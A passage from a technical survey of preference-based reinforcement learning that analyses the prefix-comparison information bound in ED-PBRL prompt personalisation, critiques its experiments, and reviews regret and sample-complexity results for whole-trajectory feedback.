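where $m$ is the average feature vector of the complete trajectories. This is the square of a sum and doesn't separate into one reward per step. A phrase that increases the distance from the average after one beginning may reduce it after another. To plan step by step, the system would have to keep track of the running total of the features. For a single 0/1 feature, that total has at most $H+1$ values. For 768 real-valued features, almost every history has its own total. Even a simple version, with a choice between adding a vector $v_h$ and subtracting it at each step, amounts to finding the signs that make $\lVert\sum_h \pm v_h\rVert$ as large as possible. The classic NP-hard problem Max-Cut, which asks for the split of a network that cuts the most links, has this form.

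Work on financial risk faces a related difficulty, since investors also care about the variance of a total that builds up over time. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that finding the policy with the highest mean reward under a limit on the variance is NP-hard in some cases. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes efficiently optimizing the mean and variance of accumulated rewards as an unsolved problem. The obstacle is the same when planning comparisons, because the variance depends on pairs of steps. However, these results don't directly determine how hard the planning problem is, since investors want low variance and a planner of comparisons wants high variance.

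Methods for whole trajectories therefore tend to choose comparisons differently. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, randomly draws a plausible reward function and computes a good policy for it. Computing that policy is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Prefix comparisons have the same difficulty from step 2 onwards, because each option then combines several states. In their main experiments, Schacht and colleagues still plan as if the user will compare single states, but then ask the user to compare partial prompts.

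## From state comparisons to partial trajectories

Schacht and colleagues justify planning with state comparisons by proving Theorem 4.2, whose formal version is Theorem B.5. It guarantees that prefix comparisons provide at least a quarter of the information that state comparisons provide about the same trajectories:

$$\tilde I^{\text{prefix}} \succeq \tfrac14\,\tilde I^{\text{state}}.$$

The tilde means that both matrices use the uniform-choice approximation, with every choice probability equal to $1/K$. Each matrix adds up the information from all $H$ steps of all $T$ sets. The theorem also assumes additive features, so the features of a prefix are

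$$\psi_h = \phi(s_1) + \dots + \phi(s_h).$$

The trajectories in the theorem are fixed. The missing term in Theorem B.3, which comes from averaging over random runs, therefore doesn't affect it.

### Two steps

Under the uniform-choice approximation, a comparison between two options with feature difference $x$ provides information $\tfrac14 xx^\top$. In the cancellation example, two prompts add "in bright sunshine" and "in watercolour" in opposite orders, so the differences are $v$ and $-v$, and the two state comparisons together provide $\tfrac12 vv^\top$. The first prefix comparison is identical to the first state comparison and provides $\tfrac14 vv^\top$. By step 2 the differences have cancelled, so the second prefix comparison provides no information. In total, the prefix comparisons provide half as much information as the state comparisons.

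If both differences are $v$ instead, the second prefix comparison has a difference of $2v$ and gives $vv^\top$. The prefix total is then $\tfrac54 vv^\top$, two and a half times the state total.

For two-step trajectories, prefix comparisons do worst relative to state comparisons when the second difference is opposite in direction to the first and 1.618 times as large. If the differences are $v$ and $-1.618v$, the prefix differences are $v$ and $-0.618v$. The state comparisons then give $0.905\,vv^\top$ and the prefix comparisons give $0.345\,vv^\top$, a ratio of 0.382.

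### The proof for any number of steps

Under the uniform-choice approximation, the information in one answer is the sum of $(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top / K^2$ over pairs of options, so it is enough to prove the inequality for one pair of trajectories in one direction $u$ and add up the results.

Let $\delta_h$ be the difference between the two states' features at step $h$, measured along $u$, and collect these numbers in a vector $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_H)$. Apart from the factor $1/K^2$, the state comparisons contribute

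$$\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_H^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

The prefix comparisons replace each difference with a running total. A matrix $S$ with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere produces these totals. For three steps,

$$S\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 \\ \delta_2 \\ \delta_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 \\ \delta_1 + \delta_2 \\ \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

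The prefix contribution is the sum of the squared totals,

$$\lVert S\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^\top S^\top S\,\delta, \qquad S^\top S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry of $S^\top S$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of prefixes that contain both step $i$ and step $j$. For any symmetric matrix $M$, $\delta^\top M\delta$ is at least $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. The eigenvalues of $S^\top S$ have a known formula:

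$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{4\sin^2\!\left(\dfrac{(2k-1)\pi}{2(2H+1)}\right)}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, H.$$

A squared sine is at most 1, so every eigenvalue is at least 1/4. Summing over all pairs and all sets completes the proof. Schacht and colleagues give the same argument for all $K$ trajectories at once, using a larger matrix.

A shorter derivation of the 1/4 doesn't need the eigenvalues. If $c_h$ is the running total at step $h$ and $c_0 = 0$, then $\delta_h = c_h - c_{h-1}$. Since $(a-b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$ for any two numbers, $\delta_h^2 \le 2c_h^2 + 2c_{h-1}^2$. Summing over all steps counts each squared total at most twice, so $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \le 4\lVert S\delta\rVert^2$.

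The largest eigenvalue gives an upper limit in the same way. The table shows the possible range of the ratio of prefix information to state information.

| Number of steps | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 0.265 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 0.259 | 29.4 |

The lowest ratio approaches 1/4 as the number of steps grows but never reaches it. Ratios near the bottom of the range occur only when the advantage switches from one prompt to the other at every step and each new difference is large enough to reverse the sign of the running total. For a ratio near the top, the same prompt must be ahead throughout.

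### What the theorem implies for the plan

The inequality still holds after adding the ridge penalty to both sides. For any set of trajectories, the approximate error score $\operatorname{Tr}(VI^{-1})$ of a V-design is therefore at most four times as high with prefix comparisons as with state comparisons.

The theorem gives a lower bound on a plan's prefix information. This bound is higher for plans with more state information, but the prefix information itself can still go down. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that Schacht and colleagues draw, that optimizing a policy for state comparisons also improves it for prefix comparisons.

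Policies that provide the same amount of state information can differ fivefold in how much prefix information they provide. The three two-step policies from the previous section all provide 1/4 unit of state information, but two prefix comparisons give 5/8 unit if the policy repeats the first kind of phrase, 3/8 if it draws again at random, and 1/8 if it switches.

State information and prefix information can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy starts with a warm phrase only 20% of the time and then repeats the same kind of phrase. Its state information is 0.16, less than the switching policy's 0.25, but its prefix information is 0.40, more than the switching policy's 0.125. A planner that moved from the repeating policy to the switching one would improve the objective but lose more than two thirds of the information that the user's answers actually provide.

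The prompt task avoids the worst of this, because the extracted policy draws each phrase independently of the earlier ones. If all $K$ policies are also identical, which the algorithm tends to produce, differences at separate steps are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel. The expected prefix information is then

$$\left(1 - \frac1K\right)\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H - h + 1)\,C_h,$$

where $C_h$ is the covariance of the features at step $h$. The expected state information is the same expression without the factor $H - h + 1$. Under the theorem's assumptions, prefix comparisons therefore provide at least as much information as state comparisons on average in this task, and up to six times as much for six steps. The plan still gives the wrong weight to each step. In prefix comparisons the first phrase appears six times and the last one once, whereas the planner counts every step equally.

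### A set of prefix answers is not one whole-trajectory answer

The theorem covers all $H$ prefix answers together, and only the last compares complete trajectories. With that last answer alone, the theorem would fail for any positive constant in place of the 1/4. In the sunshine and watercolour example, the first prefix comparison supplies all the information, because the user answers it before the second phrase cancels the difference.

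So the theorem doesn't justify planning with state comparisons and then asking for a single judgement of the finished outputs. It gives no guarantee for a system that can only show finished outputs, such as a cleaning robot whose owner comes home after the work is done.

### When the user has firm preferences

The uniform-choice approximation leaves out saturation, the loss of information when answers become predictable. This omission matters more for prefixes than for states, because differences in value accumulate along a prefix.

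The following calculation uses the exact Fisher information of the logit model and is not a published result. Two trajectories each have eight steps, and the first is better at every step by the same feature difference $v$. The table gives the coefficient of $vv^\top$ in the Fisher information for users who value that difference more or less strongly.

| Value gap per step | Eight state comparisons | Eight prefix comparisons | Ratio |
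|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 51.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 9.95 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.205 | 0.244 |

In the first row, the user is indifferent, so the approximation is exact and the ratio is close to the highest possible for eight steps. In the last row, the ratio is 0.244, which is below the 1/4 in the theorem. The approximate matrices don't depend on the user's weights, so they are the same in every row. For the user in the last row, they imply that prefixes are 25 times as informative as states, but prefixes are actually about a quarter as informative.

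By step 3, this user prefers the better prefix by 6 and picks it 99.8% of the time. The first three prefix answers provide 0.198 of the 0.205 units, and the other five add almost nothing. Each state comparison still has a gap of 2 and adds 0.105. With 20 steps instead of eight, the prefix total would hardly change, but the state total would grow to 2.10, and the ratio of prefix to state information would fall below a tenth. So no fixed fraction holds for exact information across all users and numbers of steps.

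The theorem still holds for the approximate matrices. A version for exact information needs a limit on how much two prefixes can differ in value. In pairwise comparisons, if the values never differ by more than 2, the approximation overstates the prefix information by a factor of at most about 2.4, and prefixes provide at least 10% of the exact state information. The limit must apply to the whole prefix, so with additive features it becomes harder to satisfy as trajectories get longer.

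### When prefix features don't add up

CLIP embeddings of partial prompts generally can't be exact sums, because they all have length 1, but their directions may be closer to those of the sums. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests this for the text encoders of CLIP-like models, which handle both images and text. The test embeds two words together, such as "duck" and "pond", and compares the result with the sum of their separate embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, scores almost exactly 1. BERT, a language model that interprets each word in context, scores 0.79. The CLIP-like models' text encoders are nearly as additive as Word2Vec.

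This makes the assumption more plausible than it might seem, but the test covers pairs of words rather than prompts of six phrases, and cosine similarity ignores length, which matters here. Suppose the embedding of each prefix has length 1 and points exactly in the direction of the sum of its phrase vectors, so the cosine similarity between them is 1. Suppose also that two prompts differ only in their sixth phrase, and that all seven phrase vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The first five comparisons show identical options and provide no information in either protocol. In the sixth, each sum of six perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt6$, so scaling it to length 1 divides the difference between the two prompts by $\sqrt6$ and the information by 6. The prefix comparisons therefore give 1/6 of the state information, which is below the theorem's 1/4 even though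 the approximation assumes an indifferent user. If the phrase vectors point in similar directions instead, the sum is longer and the ratio falls towards 1/36.

Scaling every prefix to length 1 also has an advantage, because values can't accumulate over the steps. The value gaps of the simulated users therefore stay within 2, and the saturation in the eight-step example can't occur. The gaps can be much smaller than 2. For one simulated user, who likes futuristic technology, the four best prompts that ED-PBRL found have true values between 0.50 and 0.57. Under the logit model, this user would pick the better of two prompts 0.07 apart 52% of the time. For these users, the uniform-choice approximation is probably accurate, and the main weakness of the theorem is the additive features.

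The planner uses the embedding of each phrase by itself, while the estimator uses the embedding of the whole partial prompt. In the language-model experiment, the judge sees only the pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes from the text. If the generator ignores a phrase, the estimator still treats that phrase as part of what the judge chose.

### Planning for prefixes directly

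The text version of the method, which trains language models to write the prompts, doesn't need Theorem 4.2. Schacht and colleagues start from four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, which were already trained on 80,000 prompts written for image generators. The copies write eight-word prompts, and CLIP embeds each prompt after every word. The information matrix comes from the embeddings of actual prefixes, whether or not those embeddings are additive.

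REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the copies. At each update, the copies write eight batches of eight sets, with four prompts per set, or 256 prompts in total. The algorithm scores each batch by the log determinant of its information matrix. It then makes the prompts in above-average batches more likely and those in below-average batches less likely. Training lasts 200 updates.

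This removes the assumption of additive features and the mismatch between the planned and actual questions. It keeps the uniform-choice approximation, because the score is still the covariance of the four embeddings on screen. Although the problem is no longer convex, Schacht and colleagues report that the objective improves consistently.

Training also makes the copies' prompts less alike. The average cosine similarity between prompts from different copies falls from 0.185 for the original model to 0.140 after training. This measures how varied the questions are, and more varied questions don't necessarily lead to a better estimate of someone's taste. For example, words that produce unusual embeddings would increase the variety even if the image generator couldn't use them.

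### What the experiments compare

The two main experiments use the original method with the fixed list of phrases. Both the planned and the random questions compare prefixes, so the experiments test how questions are chosen, not whether asking about states is better than asking about prefixes or complete prompts.

Testing that would require asking the same user about the same prompts in all three ways.

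### Simulated users with a known taste

The first experiment uses three artificial users, each with a weight vector that is the CLIP embedding of a sentence. One sentence is "An image with warm colors depicting bright sunshine", and the other two describe medieval times and futuristic technology. Each user's choices follow from these weights and the embeddings of the partial prompts, so they require no images. The estimated weights can then be compared with the true ones.

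Schacht and colleagues vary the number of sets from 10 to 110 and repeat each condition 25 times. They measure the angle between the estimated and true weights. They also set aside a quarter of the phrases for testing, build 5,000 pairs of prompts from them, and measure how often the estimate picks the wrong prompt.

Planned questions produce lower error than random questions on both measures for the user who likes sunshine, and the results for the other two users show similar trends. This is the clearest evidence for the method, because both estimates are evaluated on the same test and the advantage also holds for phrases that the user never saw during training.

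The setting is also favourable because the users' tastes are exactly linear in the features the estimator uses, and even the weight vectors come from the same text encoder. The planner's approximations are the main source of mismatch. A real person's taste for sunshine may be impossible to represent with any weighting of CLIP's 768 numbers.

### A language model as the judge

In the second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that can interpret images, stands in for the user. Schacht and colleagues instruct it to act as an art reviewer and pick the picture that best fits a style they describe. They train on up to 50 sets and measure how often the estimate predicts GPT-4.1-mini's 60 choices in 10 other sets. They do this three times for each of ten styles, with different test sets each time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

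These are the results after 50 training sets, with the strongest of the four ridge penalties they tried ($\lambda = 100$).

| Style | Planned questions | Random questions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Watercolor | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
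| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |
| Average | 60.4% | 51.1% | +9.4 |

Planned questions did better for seven styles and worse for three. The average gain is 9.4 points, but the gain varies so much between styles that ten are too few to estimate it precisely. Treating the styles as a random sample gives a standard error of about 5.3 points and a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +21. Planned questions most likely tend to help, though these figures alone don't establish it.

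Schacht and colleagues report that planned questions keep accuracy at about 60% at every training size, while random questions do considerably worse with less data. Ten planned sets, with 60 answers, would then be more useful than 50 random sets, with 300. This fits their claim that planning reduces the number of questions a user has to answer. *Efficient Generative Models Personalization via Optimal Experimental Design*, an earlier workshop version by Schacht, Mutny and colleagues, described the reduction as substantial, but the abstract of the 2026 version omits that word.

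The flat curve is also a little strange, because five times as many answers should improve the estimate unless something else limits the accuracy. The judge's choices may be partly unpredictable, or the linear model may be unable to represent the styles any better.

The test questions are a more serious problem. The protocol, as described, assigns 60 sets to each combination of style and method and takes the test sets from among them, so each method seems to be tested on different questions, planned for one and random for the other. The planner chooses options whose features are far apart, and choices between such options are often easier to predict. Part of the 9.4 points could therefore come from an easier test instead of a better estimate. An easier test could also help explain why accuracy is already high after ten sets. Scoring both estimates on the same questions, as in the experiment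 with artificial users, would resolve this.

### One human participant

The human evidence is a preliminary study that shows results for one participant, who described their taste as "foresty images with a lot of green, nature and landscapes". The participant answered questions during the exploration phase and then chose four new starting prompts, including "A novice boxer" and "Half open window". For each prompt, Schacht and colleagues show the highest-ranked pictures from the model trained on planned questions next to those from the model trained on random questions.

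The comparison is qualitative and doesn't measure how well either model predicts the participant's choices. The participant's taste is also close to the forest and landscape styles, where random questions did better with the language model as judge.

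## Guarantees proved from whole-trajectory comparisons

ED-PBRL can plan with visitation measures only because it plans for questions about single states. Researchers have nonetheless proved guarantees for whole-trajectory feedback since 2019, in some cases for rewards that are not additive. Some of the algorithms with these guarantees are impractical to run, and the number of answers that a proof requires can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectories.

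### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their algorithm keeps a distribution over rewards and another over transition probabilities. In each round, it draws rewards and transition probabilities twice from these distributions and computes the best policy for each draw. It runs each policy once, the user picks the better run, and the algorithm updates its distributions. While the distributions are wide, the two policies tend to differ, so the system explores. As the distributions narrow, both policies approach the optimal one.

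The algorithm uses standard methods, computing policies by value iteration and estimating rewards by ridge regression, so it is practical whenever the states are few enough to list. In three simulated tasks, it was competitive with a similar algorithm that received the numerical reward at every step.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps of experience, the expected regret is of order

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

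Regret here is the total reward that both runs lose relative to the optimal policy. It grows only as $\sqrt T$, so the loss per step goes to zero. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how much experience is enough, and it requires additive rewards.

It also replaces the logit model with a linear one, in which the user picks the better run with probability 1/2 plus $c$ times the gap in value. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so $c$ times the largest gap must be at most 1/2. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, two runs can differ by up to $H$, so $c$ can be at most $1/(2H)$. The bound above is stated in reward units that make $c$ equal to 1. Converting it back to the original units multiplies it by at least $2H$, so the bound depends on the horizon even though $H$ doesn't appear in it.

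Standard proofs for numerical rewards include a step that fails with comparisons. Novoseller and colleagues avoid this step by bounding the *information ratio*, which is the squared expected regret of a round divided by the information the round provides about which policy is optimal. If this ratio is bounded, the learner can't keep losing reward without also learning about the optimal policy. The difficulty with comparisons therefore came from the older proof technique.

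### Preferences without a hidden reward

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed how many comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy. According to *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the earlier paper models preferences between trajectories without a hidden reward, but relies on an algorithm for comparing options that requires the preferences to have a certain structure.

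Without any structure on preferences, a best policy may not exist, because a user with cyclic preferences may prefer another run to whichever one the system chooses. *Strong stochastic transitivity* rules out such cycles by requiring that if run X usually beats run Y and Y usually beats run Z, then X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. The *stochastic triangle inequality* limits X's advantage over Z (its probability of winning minus 1/2) to the sum of X's advantage over Y and Y's advantage over Z.

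The logit model satisfies both conditions. The user with $\theta^* = (2, 1)$ picks sunshine over watercolour and watercolour over cloud, each with probability 0.73. The conditions then require her to pick sunshine over cloud with a probability between 0.73 and 0.96, and the model gives 0.88. Dropping the hidden-reward assumption therefore extends the guarantee to more kinds of user, though not to those with cyclic preferences.

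### Dueling RL and the constant κ

Pacchiano and colleagues again assume a hidden reward and the logit model, but they drop additivity. They assume only that the return is linear in known features of the whole trajectory. This covers the user who likes watercolour and photographs separately but hates them together, as long as one of the features records the combination. The best next action may then depend on everything that came before.

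When the transition probabilities are known, the algorithm fits the weights by maximum likelihood and keeps every policy that could still be optimal given the uncertainty in the fit. It then picks the two of these policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have covered poorly. It runs each policy once and asks the user to compare the two resulting trajectories.

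The regret bound contains a constant that measures how predictable an answer can become:

$$\kappa = \max \frac{1}{p(1-p)} = 2 + e^{Z} + e^{-Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is the largest possible gap in value between the two options. If the user is always indifferent, $\kappa$ is 4. If totals can differ by 6, it is about 405. With $d$ features and $T$ rounds, the regret for large $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$\kappa\, d\sqrt{T},$$

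up to logarithms. The factor $d\sqrt T$ is close to the best possible, because it matches known lower bounds for the simpler problem of learning a linear reward in one step from numerical feedback.

The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives the bound as $SHd\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Here $S$ is apparently a limit on the length of the weight vector. It can't be the number of states, because Pacchiano and colleagues say the bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The abstract also omits $\kappa$, which they treat as a constant in their discussion. A remark after the theorem includes only $\sqrt\kappa$, but the theorem's formula also has a term with $\kappa$ itself.

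When the system must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains terms that depend on the numbers of states and actions. These terms also grow as $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so unknown transitions slow learning but don't change how the bound scales with $T$.

The theorem assumes that the system can search all policies that depend on the full history, but Pacchiano and colleagues don't provide an efficient way to do so. Such a policy can choose a different action after every possible beginning of a trajectory, so the number of these policies is more than exponential in the horizon.

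### Action comparisons and trajectory comparisons side by side

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves bounds for both action comparisons and trajectory comparisons. The learner has a fixed set of $n$ answers and cannot choose new questions. In the trajectory comparisons, the user compares the total rewards of two runs that start in the same state. The action comparisons use the long-term reading, in which she compares two actions by the total reward she expects if the system behaves optimally afterwards.

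The error bound has the same form in both cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

$\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the feature differences $x$ in the data, $B$ is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, and $C$ is a universal constant. The number of answers needed for a given error is proportional to $\kappa^2$.

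Let $L$ be the maximum length of a feature vector. The gap in value between two options is at most $2LB$ for single actions and $2HLB$ for trajectories of $H$ steps. The published lemma for trajectories omits the term $e^{2HLB}$ from its constant, although the proof in the appendix includes it. The omission makes longer trajectories seem to weaken the guarantee only slightly.

The table assumes that one step can contribute a gap of at most 1. The last column reflects that features also add up over a trajectory. If the differences at all steps point the same way, $\Sigma$ grows by a factor of $H^2$, and the number of answers needed falls by the same factor.

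| Steps | κ | Answers needed, relative to one step | The same, divided by $H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 405 | 6,400 | 180 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 340,000 | 5,400 |

The exponential growth comes from the same saturation that makes answers about very unequal trajectories uninformative, but the bound overstates the growth. Each answer provides Fisher information of at least $xx^\top/\kappa$. By standard large-sample theory, the squared error is then proportional to $\kappa$ at worst, not $\kappa^2$, so the extra factor of $\kappa$ is an artifact of the proof. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* has a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$ in its regret bound for trajectory comparisons, which corresponds to a single factor of $\kappa$ in the number of answers.

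The remaining factor is based on the worst case, in which every question's answer is as predictable as the most predictable one. If a system usually compares runs of similar value, the answers it receives are much more informative than that.

Comparing actions also has less of an advantage over comparing trajectories than it appears to. The limit $LB$ applies to the reward of one step when the user compares trajectories, but to the optimal total from that point on when she compares actions. If rewards at each step have the same size in both problems, that total can be $H$ times as large, and the action-based constant can grow exponentially too. The constant stays small only when the choice of action makes little difference to the eventual total, which is often true when later actions can make up for a poor one.

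### Using the estimate cautiously

A small error in $\hat\theta$ doesn't guarantee a good policy if the system maximizes the estimated reward. An option that rarely appears in the data may have a high estimate by chance, and the system would then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size above one.

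Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means evaluating each policy with the least favourable reward still compatible with the answers. In the same four-action problem, the loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. For trajectory comparisons with known transition probabilities, the pessimistic policy has a similar guarantee when the answers cover the features the optimal policy encounters, even if they don't cover every other policy.

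Zhu and colleagues could not prove a comparable result for action comparisons. Pessimism requires a cautious estimate of every policy's value, but action comparisons only give information about the value of acting optimally after the compared action. Their method works if the data cover all directions well, and the case without such coverage remains an open problem. Trajectory comparisons have an advantage here because they provide an estimate of the reward, which can be used to evaluate any policy.

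Pessimism also makes the computation easier, as a direct calculation shows. Let $x_\pi$ be the expected feature total of policy $\pi$. Apart from a constant shift in the features, the pessimistic value is

$$\hat\theta\cdot x_\pi - f\,\lVert x_\pi\rVert_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $f$ is the width of the confidence region. With additive features, $x_\pi$ is linear in the visitation measures. The first term is therefore linear and the second concave, and standard convex optimization can find the best policy when the states are few enough to list.

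To explore, *Dueling RL* maximizes the norm of the difference between two policies' expected features. This norm is convex, and maximizing a convex function can be very hard because it may have many separate peaks. The same data can therefore pose a harder problem for a system that has to choose its next question than for one that has to act cautiously, which can be easy.

### What expected features leave out

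*Dueling RL* describes each policy by its expected features, which depend only on the visitation measures when the features are additive. This avoids the cross-step terms that prevent ED-PBRL from planning whole-trajectory questions. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the actual runs provide at least about half as much coverage as the expected features would, up to a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

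However, the plan ignores variation between runs of the same policy. Comparing two runs of the policy that picks a warm or cool phrase at random and then repeats it can be very informative, but the algorithm would assign the comparison no value because both runs have the same expected features.

The convex maximization can be solved roughly when the system only needs to explore and isn't restricted to policies that could be optimal. After scaling feature space by the uncertainty, the system picks $d$ perpendicular directions and finds the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals along each one. This is slow but not exponential, since it requires solving $2d$ ordinary reinforcement learning problems. At least one of the resulting pairs differs by at least $1/\sqrt d$ of the maximum, because any vector has at least that share of its length along one of the directions. With 768 features,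 this means solving 1,536 planning problems for a guarantee of only about 1/28 of the maximum.

Another way to avoid the problem is to generate trajectories first and then choose among them. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this by applying experimental design to batches of trajectories. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) also collects exploratory trajectories before asking the user anything. A pool of 200 trajectories has only 19,900 possible pairs, so a computer can score every pair, but the pool limits how good the questions can be.

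### Turning comparisons into ordinary rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reduce learning from preferences to ordinary reinforcement learning. A simple calculation shows why such a reduction is possible. Suppose the user compares every run with the same reference run, and picks the new run with probability $p$. Under the logit model, the new run's return exceeds the reference's by

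$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If she picks the new run 73% of the time, the difference is 1. Repeating the question gives an estimate of $p$ and therefore a noisy numerical return, which any algorithm that can learn from noisy returns can use.

The choice of reference strongly affects how many answers the user must give. Suppose two runs are worth 8 and 9 and the reference is worth 0. The user picks the first run over the reference with probability 0.9997 and the second with probability 0.9999. Telling these probabilities apart by a margin of two standard errors takes about 41,000 answers for each run, while comparing the two runs directly takes about 15 answers in total. A reduction that never updates its reference can therefore make an easy problem impractical to solve.

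Whole-trajectory comparisons can also reproduce state comparisons. The system could show "a harbour, in watercolour, under grey cloud" next to "a harbour, as a photograph, under grey cloud". With additive features, everything except the medium cancels, so the answer has the same probability and the same Fisher information as a state comparison between watercolour and photograph. The two prompts differ in value by only a single step's contribution, so $\kappa$ doesn't grow with prompt length.

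This shows that whole-trajectory feedback does not inherently lead to exponential growth. However, each answer requires a new pair of runs, whereas state comparisons get $H$ answers from one pair. The system must also be able to hold the rest of the run fixed, which is easy for prompts but hard for a robot whose wheels slip. Changing one of the robot's actions may change everything that follows, and two runs will rarely match at all the other steps.

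### Why totals can be enough

Learning from labels on complete runs seems to require data about complete runs. If the data come from random choices among ten options at each of six steps, each option at a given step appears in about one run in ten, but any particular complete run appears only about once in a million. A system that could evaluate only the runs it had seen would need far more data than one that sees a reward at every step.

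*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, proves that this fear is mostly unfounded for learning from existing data. If the data cover the individual states and actions well enough, learning from outcome labels (*outcome supervision*) is statistically no harder than learning from step labels (*process supervision*), up to factors polynomial in the horizon.

An informal argument, simpler than the published proof, shows how coverage of single states can be enough. Let $e(s,a)$ be the error in the learned reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose the data have made the total error of typical runs close to zero. Consider the runs that pass through one state $s$ at the same step. A Markov state contains everything that affects the future, so in the data any common beginning can occur with any common ending. All the totals are near zero, which is possible only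 if every ending from $s$ has nearly the same error. Call it $c(s)$. The error of a single step from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$e(s,a) \approx c(s) - c(s').$$

Along a new run, these differences cancel one after another, leaving only the values at the start and the end, which are both near zero. The system can therefore predict the total reward of a run that never occurred in the data, as long as each of its steps did. Its reward for each step may still be wrong. For example, it may overvalue every first phrase by 0.5 and undervalue every second phrase by 0.5, but this doesn't change which prompt it ranks highest.

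By the same argument, any part of the reward that cancels in every comparison between possible runs can't affect which run is best. If every prompt must contain "sunshine" and "watercolour" once each, a user's preference between the two words is irrelevant. That preference would matter if the rules later allowed "sunshine" twice, so a reward learned from whole trajectories may transfer poorly to a new task.

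### How large the polynomial factor can be

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound for trajectory comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ labelled examples and rewards that can add up to $H$, the leading term of the learned policy's loss relative to another policy $\pi$ is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha}}\;H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)}{n}},$$

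up to logarithms. $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. The constant $\alpha$ comes from the preference model, and the bound gets worse as $\alpha$ shrinks. Further terms account for optimization error and for value functions that the chosen class of functions can't represent. For fixed $\alpha$, bringing the loss down to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^4C(\pi)/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

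The same work proves a lower bound for numerical outcome labels, using problems in which one of two actions is slightly better at every step. The better action has reward $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other has reward $(1-\Delta)/2$. The learner doesn't see these rewards. At the end of a run, it receives a label of either 0 or $H$, with probabilities chosen so that the average label equals the run's total reward.

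Swapping the better and worse action at one step changes the probability that the outcome label is $H$ by only $\Delta/H$. With a separate yes-or-no label for that step, the swap would change the probability of a yes by $\Delta$. Since information grows with the square of the change, the outcome label provides about $1/H^2$ as much information about the step. With six steps, the learner therefore needs about 36 times as many runs. To reach a total loss of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs instead of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The $H^4$ factor matches the upper bound's dependence on $H$.

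Part of this factor comes from the very noisy label. If the label were the sum of the separate yes-or-no labels, its variance would be about $H/4$ instead of $H^2/4$, and the learner would need only six times as many runs. So the number of extra runs needed when the steps are hidden depends on how the final label is produced, as well as on the length of the run.

### Exploring with outcome labels

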